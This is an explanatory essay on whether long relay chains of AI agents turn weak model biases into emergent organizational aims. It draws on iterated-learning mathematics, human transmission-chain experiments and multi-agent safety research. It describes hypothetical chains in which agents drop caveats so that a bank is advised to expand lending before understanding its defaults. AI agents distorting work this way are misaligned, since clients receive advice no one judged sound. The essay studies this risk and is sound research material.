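# Do Long Relay Chains Turn Weak Dispositions of AI Models into Aims of an Organization?

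## What is being claimed about long chains of AI agents?

Companies have begun to run AI models in teams, where each model has its own job and passes its work to the next. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a team an AI organization if its agents hold different roles, communicate with one another and work toward a common goal. Each agent rewrites the work a little before passing it on. One worry is that if these changes keep pushing in the same direction, the organization may come to pursue something that no single model in it strongly favours.

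In an invented example, a regional bank asks an AI consultancy how it could grow. The agents' roles come from a simulated consultancy that Shen and colleagues built. A web-search agent reports that defaults are rising at two branches and advises the bank to hold lending steady until it knows why, after which some expansion might be possible. A cost analyst shortens this to say that expansion is possible once the bank has looked into two branches. The research director sees only the analyst's version and plans an expansion with the branch review running alongside it. The communication director then writes a proposal for growth that lists the review among the later steps.

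Any one of these edits would be acceptable in an ordinary office, because summaries have to leave something out and the client did ask about growth. But the bank has now been advised to lend more before it knows why its borrowers are defaulting, and no agent in the chain considered whether it should do that and decided that it should.

### Agents, handoffs and relay chains

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It usually picks each next word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A model's disposition, or tendency to produce one kind of output rather than another, therefore shows up as a probability. Shen and colleagues use "agent" to mean a single language model given a role by a prompt (its written instructions). Many agents also have tools, such as web search or access to files. Several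 agents may be copies of one model, so the bank's analyst and research director could differ only in their prompts.

A handoff is one step in which an agent receives a message or a piece of work, rewrites it or acts on it, and passes on the result. Software developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for people who build agents, a handoff moves control of a conversation to a specialist, as when a triage agent sends a customer to a refund agent. If a manager agent asks a specialist for a summary but keeps control, OpenAI calls that using an agent as a tool. The difference hardly matters for drift, since a second agent reworks the content either way.

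A relay chain is a sequence of agents in which each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input (*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, 2026). The rest of that input varies. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave each model only its task and the previous model's text. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) let every agent see the original question as well. An agent that can see the original question has some chance to notice that the work has moved away from what the client asked for.

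### Loss, drift, amplification and aims

Messages degrade in any chain, and most of the damage may be harmless. Suppose the web-search agent gives a default rate of 4.2 per cent, the analyst writes "about 4 per cent" and the director writes "some defaults". A second run of the same chain might keep the rate but lose the names of the branches. This would be random loss, in which details disappear but in no consistent direction.

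Drift is change that accumulates over handoffs in a consistent direction. If the consultancy handles the bank's request a hundred times, and the caution keeps fading while the talk of growth survives, the chain drifts. Many runs are needed to tell whether the chain drifts, because a single proposal with a missing caveat can't show a consistent direction.

Amplification is a stronger claim, and it always needs a comparison. Suppose one agent, given the web-search report, recommends expansion in 55 runs out of 100, while a chain of thirty agents recommends it in 95. Compared with one handoff, the chain has amplified the tendency. But the same model might also recommend expansion in 95 runs out of 100 when asked about the bank without any report. That would be its prior, meaning what it tends to recommend before it sees any message. In that case, the chain has only removed the report's influence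 and returned to the prior. This could still hurt the bank, but it would not show that the organization is more disposed towards growth than its members are.

Li and colleagues define amplification relative to the first agent's output. Each agent divides probability among three candidates, and the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, measures how uneven the division is. It is zero when the three probabilities are equal and one when a single candidate has all the probability. Amplification is a later agent's average score divided by the first agent's, so a move from 60, 20 and 20 per cent to 70, 20 and 10 per cent counts as amplification by a factor of 1.5. The definition is clear, but it leaves open how the result compares with the model's prior.

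For growth to be an organizational aim, and not just a slant in one proposal, the consultancy would have to recommend it in response to quite different briefs, including ones about cutting costs or keeping staff. It would also have to find another way to pursue growth after a client rejected the first plan.

### Who has made the argument

Perez and colleagues stated the idea most carefully: "Small biases, negligible at the single output level, risk being amplified in iterated interactions". They took the framework from research on human culture, where small but regular changes in retelling can pull stories toward the same form. Such a form is an attractor, a state that chains move toward from many different starting points.

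*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay about conversations between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, puts the claim more bluntly: "recursive structures make tiny biases accumulate". The bias is a slight inclination toward spiritual themes, supposedly too small to affect an answer about flatworm genetics. The essay offers this as "just a theory" and adds the condition that the bias accumulates "absent any grounding".

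Both of these concern what happens to text. Other authors have applied the argument to systems more like working organizations. Li and colleagues hypothesize that structured workflows act as echo chambers and turn minor, partly random biases into strong preferences between demographic groups. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that "benign behavioral quirks at the individual level might compound into unwanted global outcomes". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of a longer study of multi-agent risks, calls the most serious outcome "emergent agency", meaning qualitatively new goals or capabilities that arise from collections of agents.

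Some related claims are easy to confuse with this one. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* applies an older argument about companies to AI: organizations grow more warped with each layer of hierarchy, and the damage rises faster than the number of layers. In that argument the damage comes from incentives, because everyone in the middle tries to look good to a direct supervisor, and this requires no shared bias. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", on which an AI system that starts out aligned (roughly, behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications. Their hypothesis is about changes to the system itself, whereas in a relay chain the message can change while the models stay the same. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, study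 populations whose members meet in random pairs. They separate individual bias, an agent's initial preference between equivalent options, from collective bias, an additional imbalance that comes from the interaction. The distinction is useful for chains too, though agents in a chain are arranged in a line and don't keep mixing.

### The five premises

To get from a slight lean in a model to an aim of an organization, the argument needs five premises:

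1. Each model leans slightly toward one kind of output.
2. The leans of the different agents point the same way.
3. The tilt that one agent adds survives to the next handoff.
4. The chain is long enough for the tilts to add up.
5. The result governs what the organization does.

The lean in premise 1 can be weak in two ways. It may appear only rarely, as when an analyst deletes a caveat in one report out of fifty, or it may be nearly balanced by the opposite tendency, as when a director prefers the bolder of two plans 51 times out of 100. A rare lean can matter because some changes are hard to undo. For example, an agent that never saw a deleted caveat is unlikely to restore it.

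Premise 2 is easiest to believe when the agents are copies of one model. Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so agents that share all three will tend to act alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "model monoculture" as a hazard for the same reason, and extends it to agents that share only their training heritage or their prompt. But if agents have different roles, their biases may partly cancel. For example, a compliance agent told to look for legal trouble may favor caution whenever the sales agent favors growth. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude.

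In premise 3, a tilt survives only if it is in the message and the next agent acts on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* draws this distinction for records of finished work, where a receiver may repeat a step because the record is missing or despite having it. Similarly, the research director could receive a tilted recommendation and ignore it. Survival is more likely where there is a bottleneck, a limit on how much of the previous agent's information reaches the next one. The bank's research director could not restore the original caution after receiving only the analyst's summary.

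For premise 4, the relevant measure is the effective chain length, which is the number of successive rewrites since anyone last compared the content with its source or with the world, not the number of agents. If every fifth agent in a chain of a hundred rereads the client's brief and corrects the work against it, the effective length is about five.

These four premises trade off against one another. A stronger lean needs fewer handoffs, and a longer chain can make up for agents that agree only loosely. No amount of drift can substitute for premise 5, however. A proposal that tilts heavily toward growth may sit unread, or the bank's board may reject it. Premise 5 also has the least support in the published statements of the argument. Perez and colleagues measure features of text such as toxicity and length, and Li and colleagues measure preferences among candidates, but neither group measures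 what an organization goes on to do.

### Where the objections apply

Two of the main objections are to premise 3. One is that grounding, or contact with the environment, corrects drift because agents can check the content against the original instruction, a measured result or the state of a database. A cost analyst who opens the bank's loan records will see the defaults even if the last memo left them out. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* suggests that such contact may be scarce in the middle of a hierarchy, where an agent sees other agents' reports. It claims that only the very top and the very bottom are in touch with reality.

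The other objection to premise 3 is that verification, meaning a test or review that accepts work, rejects it or sends it back, can stop a lean from building up. If a reviewer catches the missing caveat at the second handoff, the third can't build on the omission. How much protection this gives depends partly on premise 2, because a reviewer that is a copy of the model it reviews may share the lean and accept the tilted version.

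Premise 4 is open to the objection that real chains are too short. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can and to add specialists only when they bring a material benefit. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* is sympathetic to the worry but leaves open how likely long chains of automation with no human in the loop are. A human in the loop shortens the effective chain only by going back to the source. A manager who reads the last draft, likes it and forwards it adds another handoff.

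### Why tests of a single model could miss the effect

Developers mostly test models one at a time. If the argument is right, a model could pass every such test and still contribute to an outcome that its developer would never accept. One reason is that weak preferences are hard to detect. A tester needs nearly 20,000 trials to tell a 51–49 preference from an even split, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real difference. A tester who did find the preference would probably dismiss it, because it is negligible for a single output.

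The inputs also differ. A test usually starts from a prompt that a person wrote, whereas an agent deep in a chain works on text that other models have already reworked. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models increasingly interact over many steps, yet most benchmarks, and the human ratings that developers use in training, are based on a single exchange. Training has since changed somewhat. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers now train models to work as subagents, under an agent that directs them. The published tests have changed less. In system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, Anderson found only some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 and one competitive business simulation, Vending Bench Arena, which pits rival agents against each other and so reveals little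 about what happens to a recommendation after thirty handoffs.

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", and want developers to evaluate organizations separately from the models inside them. That seems a sensible precaution, whether or not relay chains turn weak dispositions into aims. But developers may not have to run every organization at full length. If the agents are alike and each works only from the previous message, the way one agent changes every possible message determines what the whole chain will do. A tester could give one model a wide range of messages, including the strongly slanted ones that would appear only late in a chain, and measure the direction in which it shifts each one. The usual test gives one model one task, so it measures this shift from only one starting point.

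## When does repetition turn a weak bias into a strong one?

A tester who knows how one agent changes each kind of message can calculate the effect of a whole chain. In the simplest case there are only two kinds. The bank's report is untilted if it puts the branch review before any new lending, and tilted if it recommends expansion and leaves the review for later. We assume for now that all the agents behave alike and that each sees only the version it receives. The successive versions then form a Markov chain, which means that the next state depends only on the present one.

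### Two states and two rates

An agent that receives an untilted report tilts it with probability *a*. An agent that receives a tilted report restores it with probability *b*. If a share *p* of many such chains is tilted now, the share after the next handoff is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

The share stops changing when tilting and restoring cancel out, which happens at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Until then, each handoff multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − *a* − *b*. So if every chain starts with an untilted report, the tilted share after *n* handoffs is

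*a*/(*a* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose an agent tilts 2 per cent of the untilted reports it receives and restores 0.5 per cent of the tilted ones, so *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.005. The share of tilted reports is 2 per cent after one handoff, about 18 per cent after 10 and 74 per cent after 100, and it levels off at 80 per cent. A reviewer checking any single handoff would find nothing wrong 98 times out of 100.

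The ratio of the two rates determines where the chain ends up, and their sum determines how fast it gets there. If both rates were a hundred times smaller, the chain would still end up at 80 per cent, but after 100 handoffs it would have reached only 2 per cent.

If *b* rises to 0.018, agents restore the caution almost as often as they remove it, and the limit falls to 53 per cent. After ten handoffs, though, this chain is at 17 per cent, close enough to the first chain that distinguishing them would take a very large number of runs. Counting how often an agent drops a caveat measures only *a*, and measuring *b* requires giving agents reports that are already tilted.

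Rare changes can therefore build up if the reverse changes are much rarer still, while nearly balanced ones cannot. A director who ignores the report and picks the bolder plan 51 times out of 100 has *a* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.49, and a chain of such directors sits at 51 per cent from the first handoff onward. Lopsided rates are most plausible for omissions, which later agents can seldom undo. With *b* at zero, every chain loses the caveat in the end. (Corrections from outside the chain would raise *b*, which is why grounding matters so much later on.)

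### Agents that sample from their beliefs

The rise from 2 to 80 per cent is amplification compared with one handoff, but whether it is also amplification compared with the model's prior depends on where the two rates come from. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derived such rates from how an agent interprets what it receives. They wanted to know why human languages have so much in common, and modelled a language as something each generation learns from people who learned it the same way. This process is called iterated learning, and the mathematics is not specific to languages.

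In the model, an agent receives data from its predecessor and considers which hypotheses could have produced them. It combines the data with its prior by Bayes' rule, settles on one hypothesis, and uses it to produce new data for the next agent.

At the bank, suppose each agent considers two hypotheses, that the previous agent favoured expansion or that it favoured holding steady. Each agent's prior for expansion is 51 per cent. A memo consists of a few separate points, or signals, and each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting what its author favoured. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent starts with odds of 51 to 49 for expansion, multiplies them by nine for every point in favour, and divides them by nine for every point against. After two points for expansion, the agent assigns a 98.8 per cent probability to the previous agent having favoured it. After two points for holding, that probability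 is 1.3 per cent. If the memo has one point on each side, they cancel and the probability stays at 51 per cent.

The agent still has to turn this belief into a recommendation. It could sample, which means recommending expansion with a probability equal to its belief. An agent with a split memo would then recommend expansion 51 times out of 100.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of samplers converge to the prior. Suppose that, of 1,000 chains with two-point memos, 510 favour expansion and 490 favour holding. At the next handoff, about 55 of the 490 switch to expansion because their memos came out split or misleading, and about 55 of the 510 switch the other way, so the shares stay the same. From any other starting point, the two flows are unequal and push the shares toward 51% and 49%. Griffiths and Kalish explain less formally that the first message is a single piece of information,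 whereas the prior has its effect again at every step.

So the original message loses nearly all its influence, but the chain doesn't end up more biased than its members. If the agents in the earlier example were samplers, a limit of 80 per cent would mean that their prior was 80 per cent. The long chain would only have revealed a strong disposition that each single handoff had mostly hidden.

The proof assumes that the agents share the same prior and the same way of writing, that each works from one predecessor's data, and that each knows how likely any given memo is under each hypothesis. It also assumes that a chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If there are two or more hypotheses that a chain never leaves once it reaches them, the starting point has a permanent influence.

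### Agents that choose the likeliest answer

An agent could instead always recommend the course it thinks the previous agent more likely favoured, which statisticians call maximum a posteriori estimation. This policy gives the best chance of matching the previous agent's preference, but it leads to a very different result.

With two-point memos, an agent that chooses the likeliest answer picks expansion whenever the memo is split, because 51 per cent is more than 49. If the previous agent favoured holding, at least one point comes out wrong 19 per cent of the time, and the chain switches to expansion. If the previous agent favoured expansion, the chain switches back only when both points come out wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The two-state formula then gives a limit of 0.19/0.20, or 95 per cent, and the chain moves most of the way to that limit in about five handoffs.

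The strength of the prior has almost no influence on this number. Any prior from just over 50 per cent up to about 98.8 per cent leads to the same 95, because the prior decides the outcome only when a memo is split. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the same pattern in a model of regular and irregular word forms that Kirby built with Dowman and Griffiths. The learners in that model needed some bias toward regularity, but a tiny bias produced languages just as regular as a fairly strong one did.

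This is the best mathematical support for the idea that chains make weak biases strong, but it is more fragile than it looks because the whole effect in the bank example comes from split memos. If each memo has one point, or three, no memo can be split, so the 51 per cent prior has no effect and the chain settles at 50 per cent. In the table, the time scale is 1/(*a* + *b*), the number of handoffs after which about a third of the distance to the limit remains.

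| Points per memo | Long-run share for expansion, likeliest answer | Time scale in handoffs | Long-run share for expansion, sampling | Time scale in handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 51% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 51% | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 51% | 10 |
| 10 | 92% | 560 | 51% | 480 |

The jumps between rows are an artefact, because real memos don't come with a fixed odd or even number of equally strong points. But the dependence on ambiguity is real, and a weak bias becomes strong to the extent that messages leave the receiver undecided. Griffiths and Kalish worked through a case with two languages that use the same word for some objects. Hearing the word for one of these ambiguous objects doesn't help the learner tell which language is being spoken. If speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time, their formula puts the favoured language at 50 per cent in the long run when no object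 is ambiguous, 76 per cent when one in ten is, and 95 per cent when half are.

When asked about the bank with no memo, an agent that always chooses the likeliest answer recommends expansion every time, even though its belief in that answer is only 51 per cent. The chain's 95 per cent is therefore higher than the agent's belief but lower than the rate at which the agent recommends expansion without a memo. The disposition is weak only in the sense that a clear message overrides it. A tester would see the preference at full strength by asking the open question a few times, but would see almost none of it after supplying a clear report.

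### Agents that count the same evidence twice

Sampling doesn't always protect a chain from exaggeration. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) simulated a jury that takes a straw poll on a notepad, where each juror can read the previous juror's vote from the indentation it left. The jurors have all sat through the same trial, so the vote adds no new evidence, but they treat it as if it did. Each starts out 60 per cent in favour of the plaintiff, updates that belief after seeing the previous vote, and votes by sampling from the result. A juror who sees a vote for the defendant switches to the plaintiff 14.2 per cent of the time, and one who sees a vote for the plaintiff switches away 6.9 per cent of the time. By the two-state formula, 67 per cent of votes go to the plaintiff in the long run.

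Here the chain favours the plaintiff more than its members would alone, because a single juror with no notepad votes for the plaintiff only 60 per cent of the time. Agents at the consultancy could easily make the same mistake. The research director can properly read the analyst's memo to find out what the analyst recommends. But if both are copies of one model and have read the same search results, the analyst's enthusiasm for growth partly reflects a prior the director already shares, and a director who takes it as independent confirmation counts that prior twice.

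The effect of double counting is modest, though. With one vote per message, the long-run odds can't exceed the square of the prior odds, however much the jurors trust the notepad. A 60 per cent prior can rise to at most 69 per cent and an 80 per cent prior to 94, but a nearly balanced prior of 51 per cent can't get past 52.

### The bottleneck

If agents sample their answers, learning more from their predecessors slows the chain's return to the prior but doesn't change where it ends up. For agents that choose the likeliest answer, learning more can change both how fast the chain settles and where it ends up.

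Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths give the clearest figures in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, and is fully regular if all the meanings are in the same class. The learners' prior makes any one fully regular language 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language. Only 4 of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, so their combined prior probability is 2.3 per cent. Each learner chooses the most probable language given a limited number of examples, 5 per cent of which are wrong. With ten examples per generation, fully regular languages make up 58 per cent of the long-run total. With six they make up 70 per cent, and with three, 84 per cent. A preference that would be hard to detect in one learner ends up determining most of the outcomes, and its effect grows as learners see fewer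 examples.

Over a chain of realistic length, the effect on speed may matter more than the effect on the limit. In the bank example, moving from two points per memo to ten lowers the limit only from 95 to 92 per cent, but the chain approaches it about a hundred times more slowly. After 30 handoffs that began with advice to hold, the chain with two-point memos has nearly reached its limit, while the one with ten-point memos has switched to expansion in only about 5 per cent of runs. Longer memos would therefore protect the bank well over a chain of this length even if they left the limit unchanged. This assumes that the ten points are independent. Ten sentences that all rest on one misreading of the default rate would count as roughly one point.

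A chain also takes longer to lose a message with many separate details. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports a proof that a chain of Bayesian learners loses its starting language within on the order of *n* log *n* generations, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no features that define a language.

This loss isn't inevitable. Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that even samplers can preserve a message forever if each agent gets slightly more data than the one before, with the amount growing as the logarithm of the agent's position. With the bank's numbers, about 23 data points at the first handoff, 52 at the hundredth and 66 at the thousandth are enough to give a 90 per cent probability that the advice to hold stays intact at every stage. Organizations tend to pass on less data at each stage, since a report usually gets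 shorter on its way up.

### Shared leans and scattered leans

So far every agent has had the same bias. To see how much this matters, we can replace the two states with a score for how strongly each report favors growth. We assume that each agent's edit moves the score 1 point toward growth on average, but that individual edits vary independently around that average by about 10 points in either direction.

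The shared part grows in proportion to the number of handoffs, *n*, while the scattered part partly cancels, so its typical size grows only with the square root of *n*. After one handoff, the shared shift is 1 point against a scatter of 10, too small to notice. After 100 handoffs, both are 100 points. After 400, the shared shift is 400 points and the scatter is 200, and nearly every run has moved toward growth. The shared part catches up when *n* reaches the square of the ratio between the per-handoff scatter and shift, so a shift half as large needs four times as many handoffs to catch up. This assumes that nothing pulls the score back and that the scale has no ceiling. Otherwise, both parts level off.

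If the agents' leans were also scattered, some toward growth and others toward caution, they would average zero across many organizations, but a single organization could still drift in one direction. A company that runs the same hundred agents in the same roles every day gets the same hundred leans every day. If each lean is 1 point one way or the other at random, the net shift will typically be about 10 points, always in the same direction. Another company with different agents might find that its reports shift the opposite way. Variety among agents reduces drift a great deal, here from 100 points to 10, but may not eliminate it.

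### Chains of unlike agents

Averaging agents' biases is also misleading when some agents respond to messages more than others. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners of an artificial language with an optional grammatical rule. Half had a strong bias against the rule and on their own would follow it in 9 per cent of sentences. The other half had a weak bias toward it and would follow it in 67 per cent. These average 38 per cent, but mixed chains settled at 27 per cent. The weakly biased learners fell to 36 per cent, while the strongly biased ones rose only to 17.5 per cent.

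The strongly biased learners win because they need a lot of evidence before they change their behaviour, whereas the others adjust to whatever they hear. Jurors who ignored the notepad had a similar advantage. Their prior for the plaintiff was 40 per cent, and when they made up half of the jury, the long-run vote for the plaintiff was 43 per cent. Jurors who trusted the notepad would have reached 67 per cent on their own. In the longer journal version, Navarro and colleagues conclude that the group's outcome may not match any individual or the population average.

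When agents of different types are placed at random in the two-state chain, the chain behaves as if *a* and *b* were the averages of their rates. An agent that often changes messages contributes far more to those averages than one that mostly passes them on. For example, if every agent has the nearly balanced rates *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.018, the share of tilted reports approaches 53 per cent. If one agent in ten is instead a sales agent that tilts half the untilted reports it receives and never restores a tilted one, the limit rises to 81 per cent. An average of the two types' separate limits, weighted by their numbers, would be only 57 per cent.

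This makes it less likely that a mixture of roles in an AI organization will cancel out a common lean. An outcome that nine agents in ten barely favour may come from one agent that favours it strongly. That can be dangerous, but the cause is then one strong disposition rather than many weak ones adding up, and a developer who tested each role separately would have a good chance of finding it. The result also doesn't depend on agents being arranged in a chain. Josserand, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, placed a biased minority in simulated social networks of various shapes and sizes, and the shared language still moved toward the minority's preference, although the minority adapted as well.

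Transmission can also hide a bias that every member has. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) models learners who hear two plural markers and expect each noun to consistently take one. If each person learns from one other, small chance differences grow. Someone happens to use the first marker slightly more often for "giraffe", the next learner exaggerates this, and eventually the word always takes that marker. But if each person learns from the pooled speech of several others, one speaker's chance variations offset another's, and the language can stay variable even though everyone prefers consistency. An earlier paper, *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009), shows that once learners draw on several predecessors, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone.

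A research director who reads five analysts' reports would get some of this protection, but only against biases that differ from one analyst to the next. If the analysts were five copies of a model that leans toward growth, all five reports would lean that way, and pooling them would only make the shared bias look better supported.

### Which kind of learner is a language model?

If language models sample their answers, long chains return to the models' priors. If they choose the most likely answer, weak internal preferences can determine most outcomes, provided that messages are often ambiguous. The evidence so far doesn't settle which description fits better, and this may vary by task.

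Models seem to update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, at least on simple problems. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a biased coin. The models often began with a skewed idea of how coins fall, but they moved toward the right answer as they saw more flips, and most of their errors came from the starting point rather than the updating. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the bias. If this carries over to organizations, what an agent reads in the previous agent's report may influence it more than what its own prompt tells it to expect. However, a consultancy report is very different from a series of coin flips. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more cautiously that Bayesian models can help to explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and this is probably the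 right way to treat the calculations above.

How a model gets from belief to answer is less clear. Language models pick words at random, and developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model takes the most likely word every time. But random wording doesn't imply a random recommendation. A model could phrase its advice to the bank in a hundred different ways and recommend expansion in all of them. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this distinction using a task in which models estimate proportions. Researchers had been running chains of model answers to uncover the models' priors, a method borrowed from psychology that is valid only if the models sample their answers. If a model decides deterministically, the chain may settle somewhere other than its prior.

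The assumption that chains forget where they started may also fail for language models. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase sentences, or translate them into another language and back. Some chains fell into a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. The outcome depended on factors such as the temperature and the first sentence. If different starting sentences lead to different recurring sets, there is no single long-run share to calculate. An organization could then have several attractors, and the client's first brief would determine which one it reaches.

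Chains of models needn't move steadily in one direction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that applies the result of Griffiths and Kalish to models that learn from their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way. Under that condition, repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, though for samplers the amplification stops at the prior. The 2026 paper's own experiments retrained models on their own output, which changes the model as well as the text, and some features of the language didn't move in one direction throughout. A two-state chain with small rates always approaches its limit steadily, but a chain with many states can move one way for a while and then turn back, so ten handoffs of real text don't reliably predict the next hundred.

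For any particular task, a developer could find out with little effort whether a model samples from its possible answers or chooses the most likely one. The developer could give the model a report whose evidence is evenly split, ask for a recommendation, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the model leans slightly toward expansion, it would recommend expansion in a little over half of the runs if it samples, and in nearly all of them if it chooses the most likely answer.

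## What have human message chains and hierarchies shown?

Psychologists began passing messages along chains of people in the 1910s. Their experiments show what happens when ordinary readers, rather than the ideal readers assumed in the calculations, rewrite one another's work. Economists later used these experiments to explain why large organizations are hard to control.

### From an owl to a cat

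Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, described the best-known experiments in his book *Remembering* (1932). One person read a text and wrote it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next person read that version and did the same, and so on.

*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) reprints a chain of versions of the ending of a Native American story, in which a wounded man falls down at sunrise, "something black" comes out of his mouth, and he dies. The "something black" became a black thing that rushed out, then a great black thing that flew out, then his soul, then his spirit, and in the last version the man simply died. An Egyptian drawing of an owl similarly turned into a black cat. One person drew the wing a little like a tail, and later people moved it to where a tail belongs and added whiskers.

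These changes kept turning strange things into familiar ones, and what counts as familiar depends on who is in the chain. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter from a reprint of the book, Bartlett observes that the final form of a story or design differs from one social group to another. He also compared English chains with Indian ones and found that each group changed the story in its own way. A tendency that a chain's members share can therefore survive many handoffs and shape the result, as the argument about AI organizations requires.

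Bartlett also noticed that stories gained explanatory links as people tried to make sense of them, while arguments lost theirs and shrank to a bald statement of conventional opinion. A consultancy report is closer to an argument. If it changed the same way, later versions would keep the advice to hold lending steady but leave out the rising defaults that justified it.

Later psychologists heavily criticized Bartlett for publishing selected chains and no statistics. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that he also overstated how unreliable memory is. He chose an exotic story because he expected it to change, and his theory implies that material people find familiar should survive fairly well, though he found that familiar texts changed too. His participants also worked from memory, whereas an AI agent usually has the previous text in front of it as it writes. The amount of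 loss in his chains is therefore a poor guide to the loss in AI chains, but text can drift toward the familiar even when nothing is forgotten.

The experiments also don't show a weak disposition becoming strong. Ost and Costall point out that Bartlett saw the process as ultimately conservative, with the material settling into a form the group already found normal. Most English people drawing an animal would presumably have drawn something more like the cat than the hieroglyph even without the chain, so in the terms used earlier, the chain probably returned to a strong prior.

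### From a warning to a rule

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, ran much larger chains and measured the results. Participants read about an imaginary island where two groups live, the Hibbles and the Glerks. One text explained that purple berries are unsafe for Glerks to eat because they are poisonous to Glerks. Each participant imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child about the island. Each person in the next generation read one of these messages, picked at random, and wrote their own.

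The main study used five dangers of this kind and ran for four generations, with about 90 people per generation for each danger. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,859 people. Participants also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

The original texts stated facts about danger but no rules. Over the generations, more and more people wrote only "Don't eat the purple berries" and left out the reason. Agreement that the action was forbidden averaged 3.48 among people who had just read the original text, and 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so people went, on average, from slightly doubting that there was a rule to believing there was one.

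Partington and colleagues attribute this to two habits. Teachers like to be brief, and an instruction is often the shortest useful thing to say. Learners tend to treat an instruction given without a reason as a rule. As with the bank's deleted caveat, people later in the chain can seldom restore a missing reason, so the losses accumulate.

Four smaller studies varied the starting text or the audience. In one, Glerks only found the berries "icky", and a rule still emerged. In another, the berries were dangerous only to Hibbles, but the parents were still Glerks. The share of participants who wrote a bare instruction that Glerks should avoid the berries rose from 9 per cent in the first generation to 44 per cent in the fourth, although the berries were no danger to Glerks. A further study began with an explicit ban, which mostly lasted. In the fourth generation, 63 per cent of the messages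 were still bare instructions, and agreement that eating the berries was forbidden averaged 4.93. Some participants added a reason they had not been given, that the berries must be unsafe.

Belief in a rule rose in the chains that began without one and fell slightly in the chains that began with one. An attractor between the two starting points would produce this pattern, but four generations are too few to locate it.

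Partington and colleagues describe their result as an accumulation of small biases. The bias towards brevity may well be small, but the readiness to see rules looks fairly strong. In the "icky" study, people who received a bare instruction rated the action 1.25 points more forbidden on a six-point scale than people who were also given a reason. That is a large difference, and it appears in a single step. The original text contained little that would trigger this disposition, but the chain gradually produced messages that did.

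### Is a new rule a new aim?

A rule of this kind has some of the features of an organizational aim. No one in the chain set out to create it, it emerged from several different starting points, and it then lasted. It could also change what people do after the original reason for it is gone. Suppose the web-search agent's memo to the bank is handed off a few times, until only the instruction "Do not increase lending at these branches" remains. The bank then finds and fixes the cause of the defaults, but agents that have only the instruction keep turning borrowers away.

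Shortening the same memo made the caution fade in the earlier version, where the agent dropped the advice, and harden in this one, where it dropped the reason for the advice. So knowing that agents tend to shorten messages isn't enough to predict which way an organization will drift. We would also need to know which parts of a message they treat as dispensable.

The experiment didn't show other features of an aim. Participants wrote messages and rated statements, but nobody observed how they acted. The experimenters also didn't try to overturn a rule to see whether it came back. A ban on eating berries gives people little reason to look for another method when one fails. Partington and colleagues suggest that norms may be easier to overturn when people have forgotten their purpose, which would make them rather fragile aims.

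### Distortion between ranks

People in offices often have something to gain from changing a message, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments. The economists who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s started from this incentive. Gordon Tullock assumed that officials, like other employees, want promotion and prestige as well as the public good, as Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* explains. An official whose promotion depends on a superior has a reason to report what the superior would like to hear. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Tullock compared communication through the ranks to the children's game of whispering down the lane.

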